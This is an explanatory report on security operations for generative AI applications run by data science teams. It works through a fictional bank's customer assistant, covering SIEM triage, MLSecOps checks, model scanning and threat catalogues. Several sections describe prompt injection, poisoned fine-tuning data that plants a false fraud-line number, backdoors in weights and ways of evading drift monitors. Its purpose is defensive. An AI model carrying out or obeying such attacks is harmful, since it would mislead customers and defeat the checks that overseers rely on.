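# Security operations for generative AI systems owned by data science teams

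## How security operations, DevSecOps and generative AI applications work

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's computer systems for attacks, investigates alerts and starts the response. Large organisations often staff their own SOC, while others buy the service from a firm that monitors many clients. A generative AI application is software built around a model that produces text, images or code on request. Many of these applications use a large language model, which is trained on a very large body of text to continue or answer the text it receives. In many organisations, a data science team of data scientists, data engineers and machine learning engineers builds the application and runs it day to day. SOC analysts specialise instead in servers, laptops, networks and user accounts.

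In this example, a fictional bank's data science team has built an assistant that answers customers' questions. Before turning to the assistant, the example shows how the bank's SOC handles a familiar problem, a stolen password.

### One alert, from log to recovery

At 02:14 on a Sunday, somebody uses an administrator's account to sign in to one of the bank's file servers from a country where that administrator has never worked, and starts copying folders. The server logs the time, account, network address and result of each action. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an event as any observable occurrence on a computing asset, including the installation of an update. Nearly all events are harmless.

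The server forwards its log to the SIEM (security information and event management), the system that collects logs from many sources and runs detection rules over them. The Australian government's guidance *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) explains that one device may label a sender's address "src_ip" and another "sourceAddress", and their clocks may use different time zones, so somebody has to reconcile the formats before any rule can compare them. An organisation that forwards logs from only ten of its twelve directory servers, the machines that hold staff accounts, has a blind spot at the other two. But forwarding logs that have no value for spotting attacks makes the analysis worse and the bill larger.

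The SIEM runs its detection rules over these records. The bank's rule might raise an alert whenever an administrator's account signs in from a new country and opens more than 200 files within ten minutes. Other rules compare activity with a baseline, a record of what is normal for that account or machine. People have to write these rules and keep tuning them, but attacks are so rare that even accurate rules can produce mostly false alerts. Suppose ten million events reach the SIEM in a day and ten of them belong to attacks. Rules that catch all ten (a recall of 100%) and wrongly flag 1% of the harmless events (a false positive rate of 1%) produce about 100,000 alerts. Their precision, the share of alerts that are real attacks, is then about 0.01%. Cutting the false positive rate tenfold still leaves a thousand false alerts for every real one. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven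 Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, cite a similar measurement from one large SOC, where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack.

Sorting alerts is called triage. Most SOCs divide their analysts into three tiers. Tier 1 takes the first look and either closes an alert or escalates it, tier 2 investigates what tier 1 escalates, and tier 3 does forensic work and hunts for attackers who have set off no alert. Tier 1 analysts are typically the most junior, yet their decisions matter a great deal. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, point out that a closed alert may never get a second look, so a wrongly closed one lets the attack continue unseen. Many alerts also correctly match a rule but come from innocent behaviour. Of the 1,247 alerts they drew from four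 days of recorded company activity, 433 came from a single rule for successful mail-server logins, and none of those was an attack.

*'Give Me Structure'* (Kersten, Mulders and colleagues, 2023) describes four kinds of evidence that an analyst like the one at the bank checks: whether the alert is relevant to the systems under watch, whether other alerts fired around the same time, how the affected machine normally behaves, and whether anything shows that the attack worked. A playbook, a written procedure for responding to one type of incident, is supposed to guide these checks, but playbooks go out of date or stay too general, and much of what analysts know isn't written down. Kersten and colleagues worked with senior analysts at a commercial SOC to turn the four kinds of evidence into a fixed sequence, then tested it with ten of that SOC's tier 1 analysts. Those who followed the sequence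 were 2.5 times more likely to judge an alert correctly. The trial was small and covered only network alerts at one firm, but it suggests that knowing what to look for matters a good deal.

The Sunday login goes to a tier 2 investigator, who rebuilds the order of events, looks for the same account on other machines and tries to find the root cause. In this case, a fake login page captured the administrator's password. Once the activity meets the bank's written criteria, the SOC declares an incident, which is roughly an event that actually or imminently endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. Nelson and colleagues advise ranking incidents by factors such as the importance of the system and the data at risk, rather than handling them in order of arrival.

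The next step is containment, which stops the attack from spreading or continuing before anyone fixes its cause. The SOC disables the account and cuts the file server off from the network. Some SOCs use a SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) platform to carry out parts of a playbook automatically. The Australian guidance warns that a badly configured platform can mistake normal behaviour for an attack and shut down a working service. After containment, the team removes whatever the attacker left behind, such as malware or extra accounts. To recover, the team checks that the backup is clean, restores the server from it, and asks the system's owner to confirm that everything works.

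At several of these steps somebody has to know what normal looks like, and for a file server the SOC usually does.

### DevSecOps and its counterpart for models

DevSecOps is the practice of building security checks into every stage of software development, release and operation. It grew out of DevOps, in which developers and operations staff share tools and release small changes often. *Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)*, a 2025 guide from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), attributes the change to release schedules that had become too fast for a single security review at the end. The usual checks start with threat modelling, in which the team works out at the design stage how someone might attack the system. Static analysis searches source code for flaws without running it, and dependency scanning compares third-party packages with lists of known vulnerabilities. Dynamic testing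 attacks a running copy of the software. Secret scanning looks for passwords and keys left in the code, and policy checks catch unsafe settings before release. When a developer changes the bank's mobile app, most of these checks run automatically, and a failure can block the release.

Data science teams build, deploy and run machine learning models using their own practice, MLOps, which covers training data and models as well as code. OpenSSF divides MLOps into nine stages, from planning and data preparation through experiments and automated deployment to serving and monitoring. Teams retrain models as new data arrive. MLSecOps adds security to each stage.

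SOCs and data science teams use "monitoring" to mean different things, which causes some confusion. For a SOC, it means looking for attackers. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *MLOps Overview* (2025), monitoring a model mostly means checking response quality, bias and drift, the gradual movement of live data away from the training data. Both kinds of monitoring use telemetry, the records a system emits about its own activity. But a data science team can have many dashboards while the SIEM holds no data about the model, in which case no detection rule can fire. OpenSSF's chart of roles at the monitoring stage lists a product security engineer and a machine learning engineer, but no SOC analyst.

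### The parts of the bank's assistant

The assistant appears in the bank's website and app. Suppose a customer who has signed in asks what it costs to close a savings account early and how much is in it. The hosting application, which is all the software around the model, handles the question like this:

1. It searches the retrieval store, a collection of the bank's policy documents cut into short passages, and picks the passages closest in meaning to the question.
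2. It joins those passages to the customer's question and to the system prompt, a set of standing instructions in which the data science team has laid down the assistant's tone, its limits and when to use its tool.
3. It sends the combined text to the inference endpoint, the network address at which the model accepts requests and returns output.
4. The model returns a request for the account look-up tool. The model has no connection to the account system, so the application runs the look-up, using a credential (a secret key that the account system accepts), and sends the result back to the model.
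5. The model returns an answer, and the application shows it to the customer.

The model receives the instructions, the documents and the customer's words all as text, and several kinds of attack exploit this. The assistant counts as a simple agent because the model can call a tool and work over several steps. Its one tool reads account data and cannot move money.

No single team runs all of this. The table shows a common arrangement, pieced together from the roles that the Cloud Security Alliance describes and those in the *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group. Job titles and boundaries differ a good deal between organisations.

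| Part | Who usually runs it | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The company that trained it, or in-house data scientists | An outside model provider |
| Inference endpoint | A cloud provider, or in-house machine learning engineers | The cloud provider |
| System prompt | The team that builds the application | Data science team |
| Retrieval store | Data engineers, with texts from the departments that own them | Data science team; the policy department writes the documents |
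| Tools | The application's builders write the connection; another team often runs the system behind it | Data science team; the core banking team runs the account system |
| Credentials | A platform or identity team issues them; the application's builders use them | Platform team issues, data science team uses |
| Servers for the application | A platform or cloud infrastructure team | Platform team, on rented cloud servers |

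The data science team is involved in most rows of the table. This matters more because data scientists are often not experienced in building production software, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. OpenSSF makes the same point with a fictional cloud administrator who spends most of his time helping data scientists avoid exposing credentials or overspending.

CoSAI works through a case very close to the bank's. An attacker manipulates a customer chatbot into revealing personal data from a connected database. The relevant controls are divided among the model provider, the cloud platform, the application's developer and the organisation that deployed it. An analyst who gets an alert about the assistant at 02:14 may need facts from all four.

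### Who holds the logs

The bank calls its model through a provider's interface, sending text over the network to someone else's computer and getting text back. It could instead have hosted a model in-house by downloading the model artifacts (the stored files that make up a model, such as its weights, the numbers that fix its behaviour) and running them on servers it controls. The choice matters to the SOC, even if the assistant might look the same to customers, because whoever runs a machine decides what it records and who may read the records.

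Either way, the bank's hosting application can record each customer's question, the passages it retrieved, every tool call and the final answer. But these records exist only if the data science team has chosen to log them, and the SOC can search them in the SIEM only if someone has forwarded them. CoSAI's *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems, V 1.0* (2025) recommends that SOC teams track patterns in prompts, unusual usage and response times, which goes well beyond the network traffic and system calls they traditionally watch.

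With an in-house model, the bank can log who opened or replaced the weights file, which processes ran on the inference server and who signed in to it. With a provider's model, the provider holds those records, and the bank sees whatever the product and the contract allow, perhaps counts of requests, errors and charges. What the bank can see varies by provider and settings, so the analyst needs to find out before an incident. Nelson and colleagues recommend that contracts with service providers specify who does what, including which information flows to whom and what the provider may do on the customer's behalf.

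A bank that hosts its own model can monitor more of the system than one that rents access, but only if it collects logs from the model server. A provider, however, sees traffic from many customers and may notice an attack sooner than any one of them could, so in-house hosting is not always better for the defender.

### Protecting AI systems and using AI in a SOC

"AI security" can mean protecting AI systems from attack or using AI to help a SOC with its ordinary work, and people often confuse the two. Security operations for the bank's assistant are the first kind, and CoSAI's guidance for defenders also mainly covers protection. Under an executive order of September 2026, US agencies now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "AI". NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* is therefore a project on protecting ordinary AI systems, and it includes a planned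 set of security controls for generative assistants.

In an example of the second activity, Tsegai and colleagues gave language model agents the tier 1 job of searching a SIEM and deciding whether to close or escalate each alert. Five common designs missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts. Their own design, in which one agent challenges another's proposed decision and a separate agent judges between them, missed 3.1%. The improvement is large, but the test was rather narrow. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two rules about web-server errors, and attacks made up 18% of the sample, far above the share in a live SOC. Even a perfect result would not show whether anyone had connected the bank's assistant to the SIEM.

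The two activities overlap when a SOC uses a model to read security logs. The model is itself an AI system with access to sensitive data, so the SOC has to monitor it too. CoSAI warns that such a model could leak what it reads, or that an attacker could mislead it with falsified telemetry.

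## Where DevSecOps checks fall short for AI systems

The DevSecOps checks on the bank's mobile app mostly examine code, and they work on the assistant's code too. But the assistant's answers also depend on a model, the model's training data, a system prompt and a store of documents, and most of the checks don't cover these. Engineering reviews and practice papers largely agree on what the checks miss. They offer less evidence on how well the alternatives work, because few of them tested any.

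### How data science work differs from software development

Data scientists often write code in notebooks, which keep code, results and notes in one document and let the author run one piece of code at a time. According to an opinion piece in Help Net Security, *Applying DevSecOps principles to machine learning workloads*, this work often happens outside the DevSecOps process. Secret scanners may therefore never check the notebooks for passwords left in the code.

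Data science teams also build on other people's models. Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, hosts more than two million of them, according to *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026). A team can download one and fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples. Some model files can run code as soon as a program loads them. The best-known risk comes from Pickle, a Python storage format used by PyTorch, a popular library for building models.

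Training examples change what a model does, whereas a wrong customer record doesn't change what an ordinary program does. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* quotes NIST as saying that AI blurs the "traditional boundaries between system code and system data". OpenSSF gives an example in which an attacker edits one configuration file to raise a less reliable source's share of the training data from 50% to 70%. The usual data checks may pass because every record is unchanged and acceptable on its own.

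A language model can also answer the same question differently each time, so a tester has no single correct result to compare against. Its behaviour can change without a software release, for example through automatic retraining. At the bank, the policy department can change the assistant's answers the same afternoon by editing a document in the retrieval store.

### Threat modelling, code review and static analysis

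For ordinary software, threat modelling usually starts with a diagram of the components and the data that moves between them. The team then works through a list of threats. A common one is STRIDE, which covers spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. This check adapts to AI fairly easily, because people carry it out and can add any threats they know about. *SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses STRIDE with controls specific to machine learning and takes a pedestrian detection system as its main case.

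OpenSSF warns that if a team leaves the model or the dataset off its threat model diagram, it may never plan to verify a model from outside, and a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, could reach production. Threat Dragon, a free diagramming tool, has no special support for machine learning, but teams can fill in the gaps from ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The Cloud Security Alliance has also drafted *MLOps Threat Model* (2026), which covers the whole MLOps process and was open to outside reviewers until April 2026.

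In code review, a second developer reads a change before it is merged. This works for a training script, but not for model weights, which can be billions of numbers, or for large datasets, which have too many records to read. Data validation tools such as Great Expectations partly make up for this with datasets by testing each batch for missing values, odd formats and broken rules, though they catch malformed records better than plausible false ones.

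Static analysis tools such as Semgrep and CodeQL ignore the contents of packaged files, as *VibeGuard* (2026) notes in a comparison of security tools. According to OpenSSF, typical rules will catch a dangerous general-purpose command but may miss code that loads a model unsafely.

Nguyen and colleagues show how common unsafe model loading is in public code. They started with 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged, then searched GitHub for the models' names. In a closer analysis of five software frameworks, they found 554 relevant loading calls, of which 553 matched the conditions for the flagged weakness. In 272 calls, the loading function had no safeguard against unsafe files, and in another 261 the developer had omitted or disabled one. None of the recurring code patterns checked where the model came from. Whether an attack would succeed still depends on how the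 program runs and which file it loads.

A static rule could catch many of those 261 calls, because the missing setting is visible in the code. Existing tools could therefore close part of this gap by adding such rules.

### Dependency scanning and model scanning

A dependency scanner can detect that the bank's copy of PyTorch is out of date, but *VibeGuard* points out that such tools do not inspect the artifact itself. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) notes that AI projects also rely on outside models, datasets and development platforms. A machine learning bill of materials lists all these components in one inventory, but it does not show whether they are safe.

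Model scanning is the closest substitute. A scanner checks a model file, without running it, for instructions that would execute when the file is loaded. In *Beyond F1*, Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026) tested three free scanners on 170 files they had built, some malicious and some harmless. They sorted the files into 145 groups of related files and excluded ten groups of deliberately broken files from the accuracy scores.

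| Scanner | Groups with a clear verdict (of 135) | Malicious groups found (of 70) | Harmless groups flagged (of 65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 67 | 22 | 0 |
| ModelAudit | 135 | 70 | 60 |
| Fickling | 110 | 60 | 50 |

ModelScan had a perfect accuracy score because every clear verdict it gave was right, but it failed to finish analyzing 48 of the 70 malicious groups. A release pipeline that treated an unfinished scan as a pass would have let all 48 through. ModelAudit found every malicious group, but a pipeline that blocked everything it flagged would also have blocked nearly all the harmless ones. Some teams might accept that, because ModelAudit was flagging file contents that could run code, even where these files did no harm.

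The files were artificial and covered only Pickle and PyTorch formats, so the percentages are weak evidence about real downloads. More fundamentally, none of these scanners can rule out poisoned training data or a backdoor in the weights, because in those cases the file contains no malicious code to find. For the same reason, switching to a format such as SafeTensors, which stores the weights without executable code, prevents malicious code from running when the file is loaded but does not remove a backdoor in the weights.

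### Signed builds and dataset versions

A build system can attach a cryptographic signature to a finished program. The server checks the signature before installation and rejects the program if someone has altered or replaced it. Model signing does the same for model weights, and Sigstore, a set of open-source signing tools, supports it. OpenSSF describes an insider who swaps an approved model for a tampered one just before release. A signature would expose the swap if the server verified it and checked who signed.

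A valid signature does not show that a model was good when it was signed, because a team can unknowingly train on poisoned data and sign the result. With ordinary software, another team can sometimes rebuild the program from the same source and compare the two versions. OpenSSF considers this unlikely to work for models because the same training pipeline seldom produces exactly the same model twice. It suggests testing for approximate agreement instead.

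Dataset versioning supplies some of the missing history. Tools such as DVC record which version of the data went into each model, so the team can compare two versions or return to an earlier one. If the team in OpenSSF's example had also versioned its configuration file, the shift from 50% to 70% would appear as a one-line difference, but someone would still have to look at it and find it suspicious.

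### Release tests

A bank's mobile app that rejects a malformed request in dynamic testing will normally reject the same request after release, but a language model may refuse a harmful instruction nine times and follow it on the tenth. OpenSSF notes that many defences for models are only probabilistic, which favours an attacker who can keep trying.

Suppose a prompt injection works, on average, once in 200 independent attempts. A tester who tries it ten times has a 95% chance of seeing no failure (0.995¹⁰). An attacker who tries it 500 times has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. A single pass therefore means little, and adversarial tests need many repetitions and an agreed failure rate. Garak, an open-source tool, sends a language model a range of attacks, including prompt injections. Giskard can repeat a set of behavioural tests after each retraining.

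An attacker may also alter the test data so that a bad model passes. OpenSSF suggests running the evaluation inside a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer protected from outside tampering. The environment then issues a signed record of the model, the test dataset and the score.

Some failures that look like model problems can be fixed with ordinary access controls. In a 2024 conference talk reported by ISC2, a professional body for cybersecurity staff, the Nvidia security architect Natalia Semenova described a chatbot that tells employees what they will earn next month. Without added controls, an employee could ask what the chief information officer will earn and get an answer. Testing might reveal this, but training the model to refuse would be a weak fix. Similarly, the bank's account look-up tool should return only the signed-in customer's records, whatever the model requests.

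### Tracking and patching vulnerabilities

When researchers find a flaw in a software package, they can publish it under a standard identifier. Tools such as Dependabot then warn the projects that use the package, and developers install the corrected version. Nguyen and colleagues found no mature equivalent for models. Hugging Face shows security warnings on a model's page, but no warning appears when a program loads a flagged model. It also advises developers to pin the exact version they download, but nothing forces them to.

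Of the 16,977 flagged models, 3,757 (22%) still appeared in public code, across 5,040 projects. One, a small model that classifies the sentiment of a text, appeared in 449 projects and had 24 fine-tuned descendants, only four of which had moved to SafeTensors. The overall count includes test models, and public code may differ from what a bank runs. Nguyen and colleagues think they probably undercounted, since some projects name their models in places that a code search misses.

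Models are also harder to patch. A developer can often fix a program by changing a few lines, but a model has no faulty line to correct. If the problem lies in the training data, the team has to remove the bad examples and retrain, or go back to an older model. Any models fine-tuned from the faulty one have to be fixed separately. The Cloud Security Alliance observes that teams tend to release entire new models rather than update existing ones, so even a narrow fix can alter unrelated answers and requires a full round of tests. GUAC, an open-source tool that maps how software components are related, can help a team trace which models were trained on data from a bad source.

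### Monitoring in production

In *The Hidden Security Threats Lurking in Your Machine Learning Pipeline* (2025), the Cloud Security Alliance warns that an attack could steadily degrade a model without setting off any conventional alert based on network traffic, system logs or user behaviour. The team might then blame natural drift.

Drift monitoring is the usual substitute. A tool such as Evidently or whylogs compares the statistics of recent inputs or outputs with those of an earlier period and raises an alert when the difference passes a threshold. This suits gradual changes across many requests, but it is much less useful against a single well-made prompt injection from one customer, which hardly affects the averages. Drift can also have harmless causes. For example, a change in interest rates could lead thousands of customers to ask the bank's assistant about mortgages.

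OpenSSF describes two ways attackers can evade drift monitoring. They can add misleading data slowly enough to stay below the alert threshold, or send strange but harmless inputs until staff start ignoring the alerts. A drift alert alone is therefore poor evidence of an attack. An analyst would also need to know whether anyone had recently changed the model, the documents or the prompt.

### How much of the risk is ordinary

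In *Security Risks and Best Practices of MLOps*, Calefato, Lanubile and Quaranta (2024) tried to collect what researchers and practitioners already knew about MLOps security through a multivocal review, which covers blog posts and technical articles as well as academic papers. Searches on Google and Google Scholar gave 60 promising results. They kept the 13 written sources in English that gave specific, usable security advice. Twelve came from the ordinary Google search, and the other was an academic paper. They found no further sources by following citations backwards and forwards.

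From these 13 sources they extracted 15 risks and 27 recommended practices and sorted them into eight themes:

- authentication and authorisation
- network security
- deployment security
- continuous monitoring
- privacy and ethical compliance
- secure development
- supply chain security
- security culture

Most of the risks and recommended practices were already familiar in cybersecurity. Malicious insiders and unauthorised access threaten any system, and standard defences include giving people only the access they need, isolating networks and encrypting data. Often only the target was new, such as a training dataset or a model file. Calefato and colleagues counted data poisoning, adversarial attacks (inputs crafted to cause a wrong output) and model inversion (working out training data from a model's outputs) as specific to machine learning.

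The review records recommendations made by 2023 and cannot show which attacks are common. Several of its sources are company blogs, and its list of risks leaves out prompt injection, which matters a great deal for the bank's assistant. Nine of the 13 sources recommended monitoring models and their pipelines with metrics and logs, but only one recommended encrypting and signing models.

### Stages, roles and tools in the OpenSSF guide

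OpenSSF's guide assigns people and tools to each stage of the work. The telecoms company Ericsson donated the original paper, and researchers at Ericsson and Dell extended it. A product security engineer takes part in all nine stages, alongside the roles in the table. The tools are a selection from OpenSSF's longer list of examples, which it does not claim are the best.

| Stage | Other roles | Example tools and their use |
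|---|---|---|
| Planning and design | Solution architect, machine learning engineer | Threat Dragon for threat modelling |
| Data engineering | Data engineer | Great Expectations for data checks, DVC for versions |
| Experimentation | Data scientist | MLflow for experiment records, NB Defense for notebook security |
| Pipeline development and testing | Data scientist, software developer, test engineer | Giskard for model tests, AFL++ for malformed input |
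| Continuous integration (merging and testing changes) | Machine learning, test and infrastructure engineers | Dependency-Track for packages, ModelScan for model files |
| Continuous deployment | Machine learning and infrastructure engineers | Sigstore for signatures |
| Continuous training | Machine learning engineer | Evidently for changes in data |
| Model serving | Machine learning engineer | Garak for attack tests, LLM Guard for protecting language models |
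| Monitoring | Machine learning engineer | Evidently and whylogs for drift |

The OpenSSF guide concentrates on older kinds of machine learning, such as spam detection, and takes its threats from a 2023 list that has no separate entry for prompt injection. A team with a generative assistant would have to add to the guide. The plan also depends on a security engineer who understands all nine stages, and OpenSSF lists a lack of skilled staff among the obstacles.

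### Extension or separate discipline

OpenSSF treats MLSecOps as a layer on top of existing security practice. Semenova took much the same view in her talk, saying that the stages match those of DevSecOps and that threat modelling, access management, signing and rate limits all carry over. But she expected people to struggle with details such as securing a notebook or validating unpredictable output. In a live poll, 14% of her audience said their organisation already had MLSecOps and almost half said it had no plans for it, though people who chose to attend a talk on the subject are not a representative sample. NIST's *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) likewise adds AI-specific practices to NIST's existing framework for secure software.

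In its article on hidden threats, the Cloud Security Alliance calls for "fundamentally different defensive approaches", because an attacker can change how a model behaves while the system appears to work normally. Many DevSecOps tools still work on the code, so Help Net Security's claim that they aren't effective for machine learning is too strong. Zhang and colleagues make a more practical proposal, which gives security duties to seven existing roles and creates an eighth, the SecMLOps engineer, who tests and monitors the system and responds to incidents.

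The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Zhang and colleagues build on DevSecOps, and the Cloud Security Alliance's article also describes MLSecOps as an extension of it. The camps disagree about whether the extra work needs its own specialists and methods. Existing DevSecOps guidance may not fill the gap by itself. The summary of NIST's *DevSecOps Practices* (2026), a draft that was open for comment until November 2026, presents AI as a way to automate development and does not mention securing a model.

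### One update to the bank's assistant

Suppose the bank's data science team plans to replace the provider's model with a downloaded one, fine-tune it on 20,000 past customer conversations, and run it on the bank's own servers. In 60 of those conversations, an attacker began by complaining about a card blocked abroad, then got the old assistant to repeat a false telephone number for the bank's fraud line. After fine-tuning, the new model may give that number to real customers with the same complaint.

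An extended DevSecOps pipeline would handle much of this update. The package scan covers the new libraries, and a static rule catches unsafe loading settings. The model scanner examines the downloaded file, and the pipeline holds the file back if the scan doesn't finish. The team records the dataset version and signs the fine-tuned model, and the server verifies the signature. These checks could stop a malicious file or a last-minute swap of the model. But the 60 conversations would probably pass, since they contain no code and make up only 0.3% of the data. Standard attack tests would miss the false number unless one mentioned a card blocked abroad. Too few customers have that problem to cause noticeable drift.

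A machine learning security specialist would be more likely to ask who wrote the training data. Because any customer can type into the assistant, the specialist would treat the conversations as untrusted. Searching them for telephone numbers that don't belong to the bank would expose the attack before training began. Once somebody has thought of that search, though, the team can add it to the pipeline and run it automatically on every new dataset.

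In this case the specialist's knowledge matters more than a separate process. The update also introduces new servers, accounts and credentials, and if two teams ran separate checks, each could assume the other had covered them. A single release pipeline that a specialist helps design is probably better. Neither approach provides a dependable test for a backdoor that leaves no readable trace in the data. OpenSSF acknowledges that current methods for explaining models have limited ability to reveal one.

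If the attack got through and a customer reported the false number, the team could use the dataset version to find the 60 conversations, then remove them and retrain. Meanwhile, the bank could switch back to the provider's model.

Staying with the provider would have avoided the fine-tuning, but the provider could change its model behind the same network address. The bank's release checks would not run because the bank itself had released nothing. The bank can request a fixed model version where the provider offers one, and run its adversarial tests every week as well as before each release.

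## Threat analysis for a model and its hosting application

Some attacks on the bank's assistant will get past the release checks, and the SOC has to find them in the logs. To write a detection rule for an attack, an analyst has to work out which part of the system the attacker must touch, what that part records, and which harmless events would leave the same record. Public catalogues describe the attacks well but give much less help with logs and false alarms.

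### How MITRE ATLAS and ATT&CK fit together

Many SOCs already use ATT&CK, the US non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of attackers' methods. Each column is a tactic, a goal the attacker has at a given stage, such as getting in or stealing data, and lists techniques for achieving it. MITRE (2023) modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK and describes the two as complementary. ATLAS also contains case studies, which list in order the techniques used in a documented attack, and mitigations, which are defences against particular techniques.

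The May 2026 release of MITRE ATLAS has 16 tactics, about 101 techniques (roughly 170 with sub-techniques) and 57 case studies, according to *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide by the training firm CyberDefenders. The certification body EC-Council counts 35 mitigations. In September 2025, MITRE's *Updates* (2025) listed 112 techniques and sub-techniques, 33 case studies and 26 mitigations, so the number of techniques and sub-techniques grew by about half in eight months. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly. A SOC that labels its detection rules with ATLAS techniques should therefore note which release it used.

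Fourteen of the 16 tactics come from ATT&CK, because an attacker who phishes a machine learning engineer and then moves towards the model server behaves much like any other intruder. The other two are specific to AI. AI Model Access covers the access an attacker can gain to a model, from sending it questions to holding its weights. AI Attack Staging covers preparation, such as training a copy of the model to practise on. Attackers can do much of this preparation on their own computers, where the bank has no logs.

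The boundary between ATT&CK and ATLAS has become less clear. In April 2026, ATT&CK split its Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026), but the May release of ATLAS still had a single Defense Evasion tactic. A SIEM that groups alerts by tactic name will therefore not match ATLAS Defense Evasion alerts with related ATT&CK alerts. Version 20 of ATT&CK, released on 13 October 2026, added AI-focused techniques (MITRE, *Updates*, October 2026), including prompt injection, according to Rees's *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*. Analysts can no longer assume that ATT&CK excludes attacks on the model.

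A long list of techniques doesn't show how common the attacks are. MITRE grades each ATLAS technique by the evidence for it, and "feasible" means only that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. CoSAI's July 2025 guidance for defenders therefore overstates the evidence when it describes the ATLAS techniques as "observed in production environments". A SOC can use a filter on the ATLAS website to start with the better-established techniques.

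CoSAI also criticises ATLAS for lacking the defensive playbooks that make ATT&CK usable. Cunningham and Dotter describe some progress since then, including scripts that let defenders practise against simulated prompt injection on their organisation's chatbot. ATT&CK still offers much more defensive guidance. For company networks alone, version 20 has 703 detection strategies and 106 data components, which are types of record such as file access or process creation.

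### What OWASP and NIST add

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security, has one list of ten risks for language model applications and another for agents. The 2025 edition of the language model list starts with prompt injection. It also covers "excessive agency", which means giving a model more tools, permissions or freedom than its job needs, and "unbounded consumption", which includes runaway bills and copying a model through its interface. The 2026 list for agents starts with hijacking an agent's goal, followed by misusing its tools and abusing its identity and privileges.

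Many OWASP entries describe weaknesses that a developer can fix, whereas ATLAS techniques describe what an attacker does. Excessive agency, an OWASP entry, leaves nothing in the logs for a SOC to detect until somebody exploits it. For the bank, the OWASP lists are more useful at the design stage, when the data science team decides what the account look-up tool may read.

NIST's taxonomy offers a more precise vocabulary. Its latest final edition is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition on 9 November, with comments open until 18 December. The draft concentrates on agents and indexes attacks on them separately. It classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

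These categories help an analyst choose where to look. Data poisoning happens before a customer asks anything, so its evidence is mostly in the records of how a dataset or document changed. Injection takes effect while the model is answering. Capability matters because someone who can only chat with the assistant leaves records in different systems from someone who can edit the bank's policy documents. The new edition is still a draft, so a SOC that bases its alert names on it may have to change them.

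### From an attack to its records

CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) comes closer to what a SOC needs. It pairs ten types of telemetry with the threats each could reveal, and recommends 12 fields for detection and investigation. The fields include the time, the user or machine identity, the prompt, the model's output, the model version, the retrieved documents, the tool calls and a trace or session ID that links the records of one conversation.

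Some of the fields suit other kinds of model better. For example, CoSAI suggests watching for unusually high or low confidence scores, but a chatbot doesn't normally return a dependable score for a whole answer. The pairings also don't list what else could have caused the same record, so the analyst has to work that out.

The following table applies this approach to seven threats to the bank's assistant. Where it names two experts, the analyst will often need both.

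| Threat | Target | Most useful records | Who can interpret them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | The application's control over the model | Prompts, retrieved text and the model's next action | Developer who wrote the system prompt; owner of the document |
| Poisoned training or retrieval data | The assistant's later answers | Dataset versions, document edits, retrieved passages | Data engineer; expert on the subject |
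| Malicious model artifact | The server that loads the file | Process, file and network logs | Malware analyst; machine learning engineer |
| Model extraction | The model's commercial value | Requests by account over several weeks | Data scientist; fraud team |
| Theft of data through outputs | Confidential data within the application's reach | Answers, read with the rest of the session | Owner of the data; privacy specialist |
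| Stolen credentials | The account that pays for the model | The provider's usage and billing records | Platform or identity team |
| Misuse of an agent's tools | The systems behind the tools | Tool calls with their arguments and results | Application developer; team that runs the system |

### Prompt injection

Because the model receives everything as text, words from a customer or a document can act as instructions. In a direct injection, the attacker types instructions into the chat, perhaps claiming to be a bank employee who is testing the assistant. In an indirect injection, the attacker puts instructions in content the model will read later, and a customer triggers the attack by asking an ordinary question.

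SOCs usually look for indicators of compromise, such as a known malicious network address or the fingerprint of a malicious file. CoSAI's guidance for defenders points out that these don't apply to prompt injection, since an attacker can reword the text every time. It recommends comparing prompts across sessions for recurring patterns and checking whether the model's behaviour changed at the same time. With an indirect injection, the customer's prompt looks innocent, so the analyst also needs the retrieved text.

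Plenty of harmless text looks like a prompt injection. A customer may paste in a suspicious email, full of urgent commands, and ask whether it's a scam. The data science team's weekly attack tests will look like real attacks unless the team labels them. A policy document written for branch staff may contain the sentence "Always check the customer's account type before quoting a fee", which could trigger an unintended look-up. The developer can tell the analyst whether the system prompt allows that look-up, and the policy department can confirm that it wrote the sentence.

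### Poisoned training or retrieval data

If an attacker has poisoned the training data, as in the earlier example of the false fraud-line number, analysts can find useful evidence in the data pipeline. The pipeline should show who supplied each record, when it arrived and which model the team trained on it. CoSAI's incident framework adds that an organisation should be able to track which user inputs have entered its training data. Without this tracking, an analyst who finds a malicious conversation can't tell whether it has affected the model.

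Poisoned retrieval data takes effect faster than poisoned training data because the model doesn't have to be retrained. Once an altered document enters the retrieval store, the assistant can repeat its contents in the next conversation. The document's edit history shows which account changed it, and the retrieval log shows which customers' questions retrieved it. A new passage that appears in the results for many unrelated questions deserves attention, since an attacker may have written it to reach as many people as possible.

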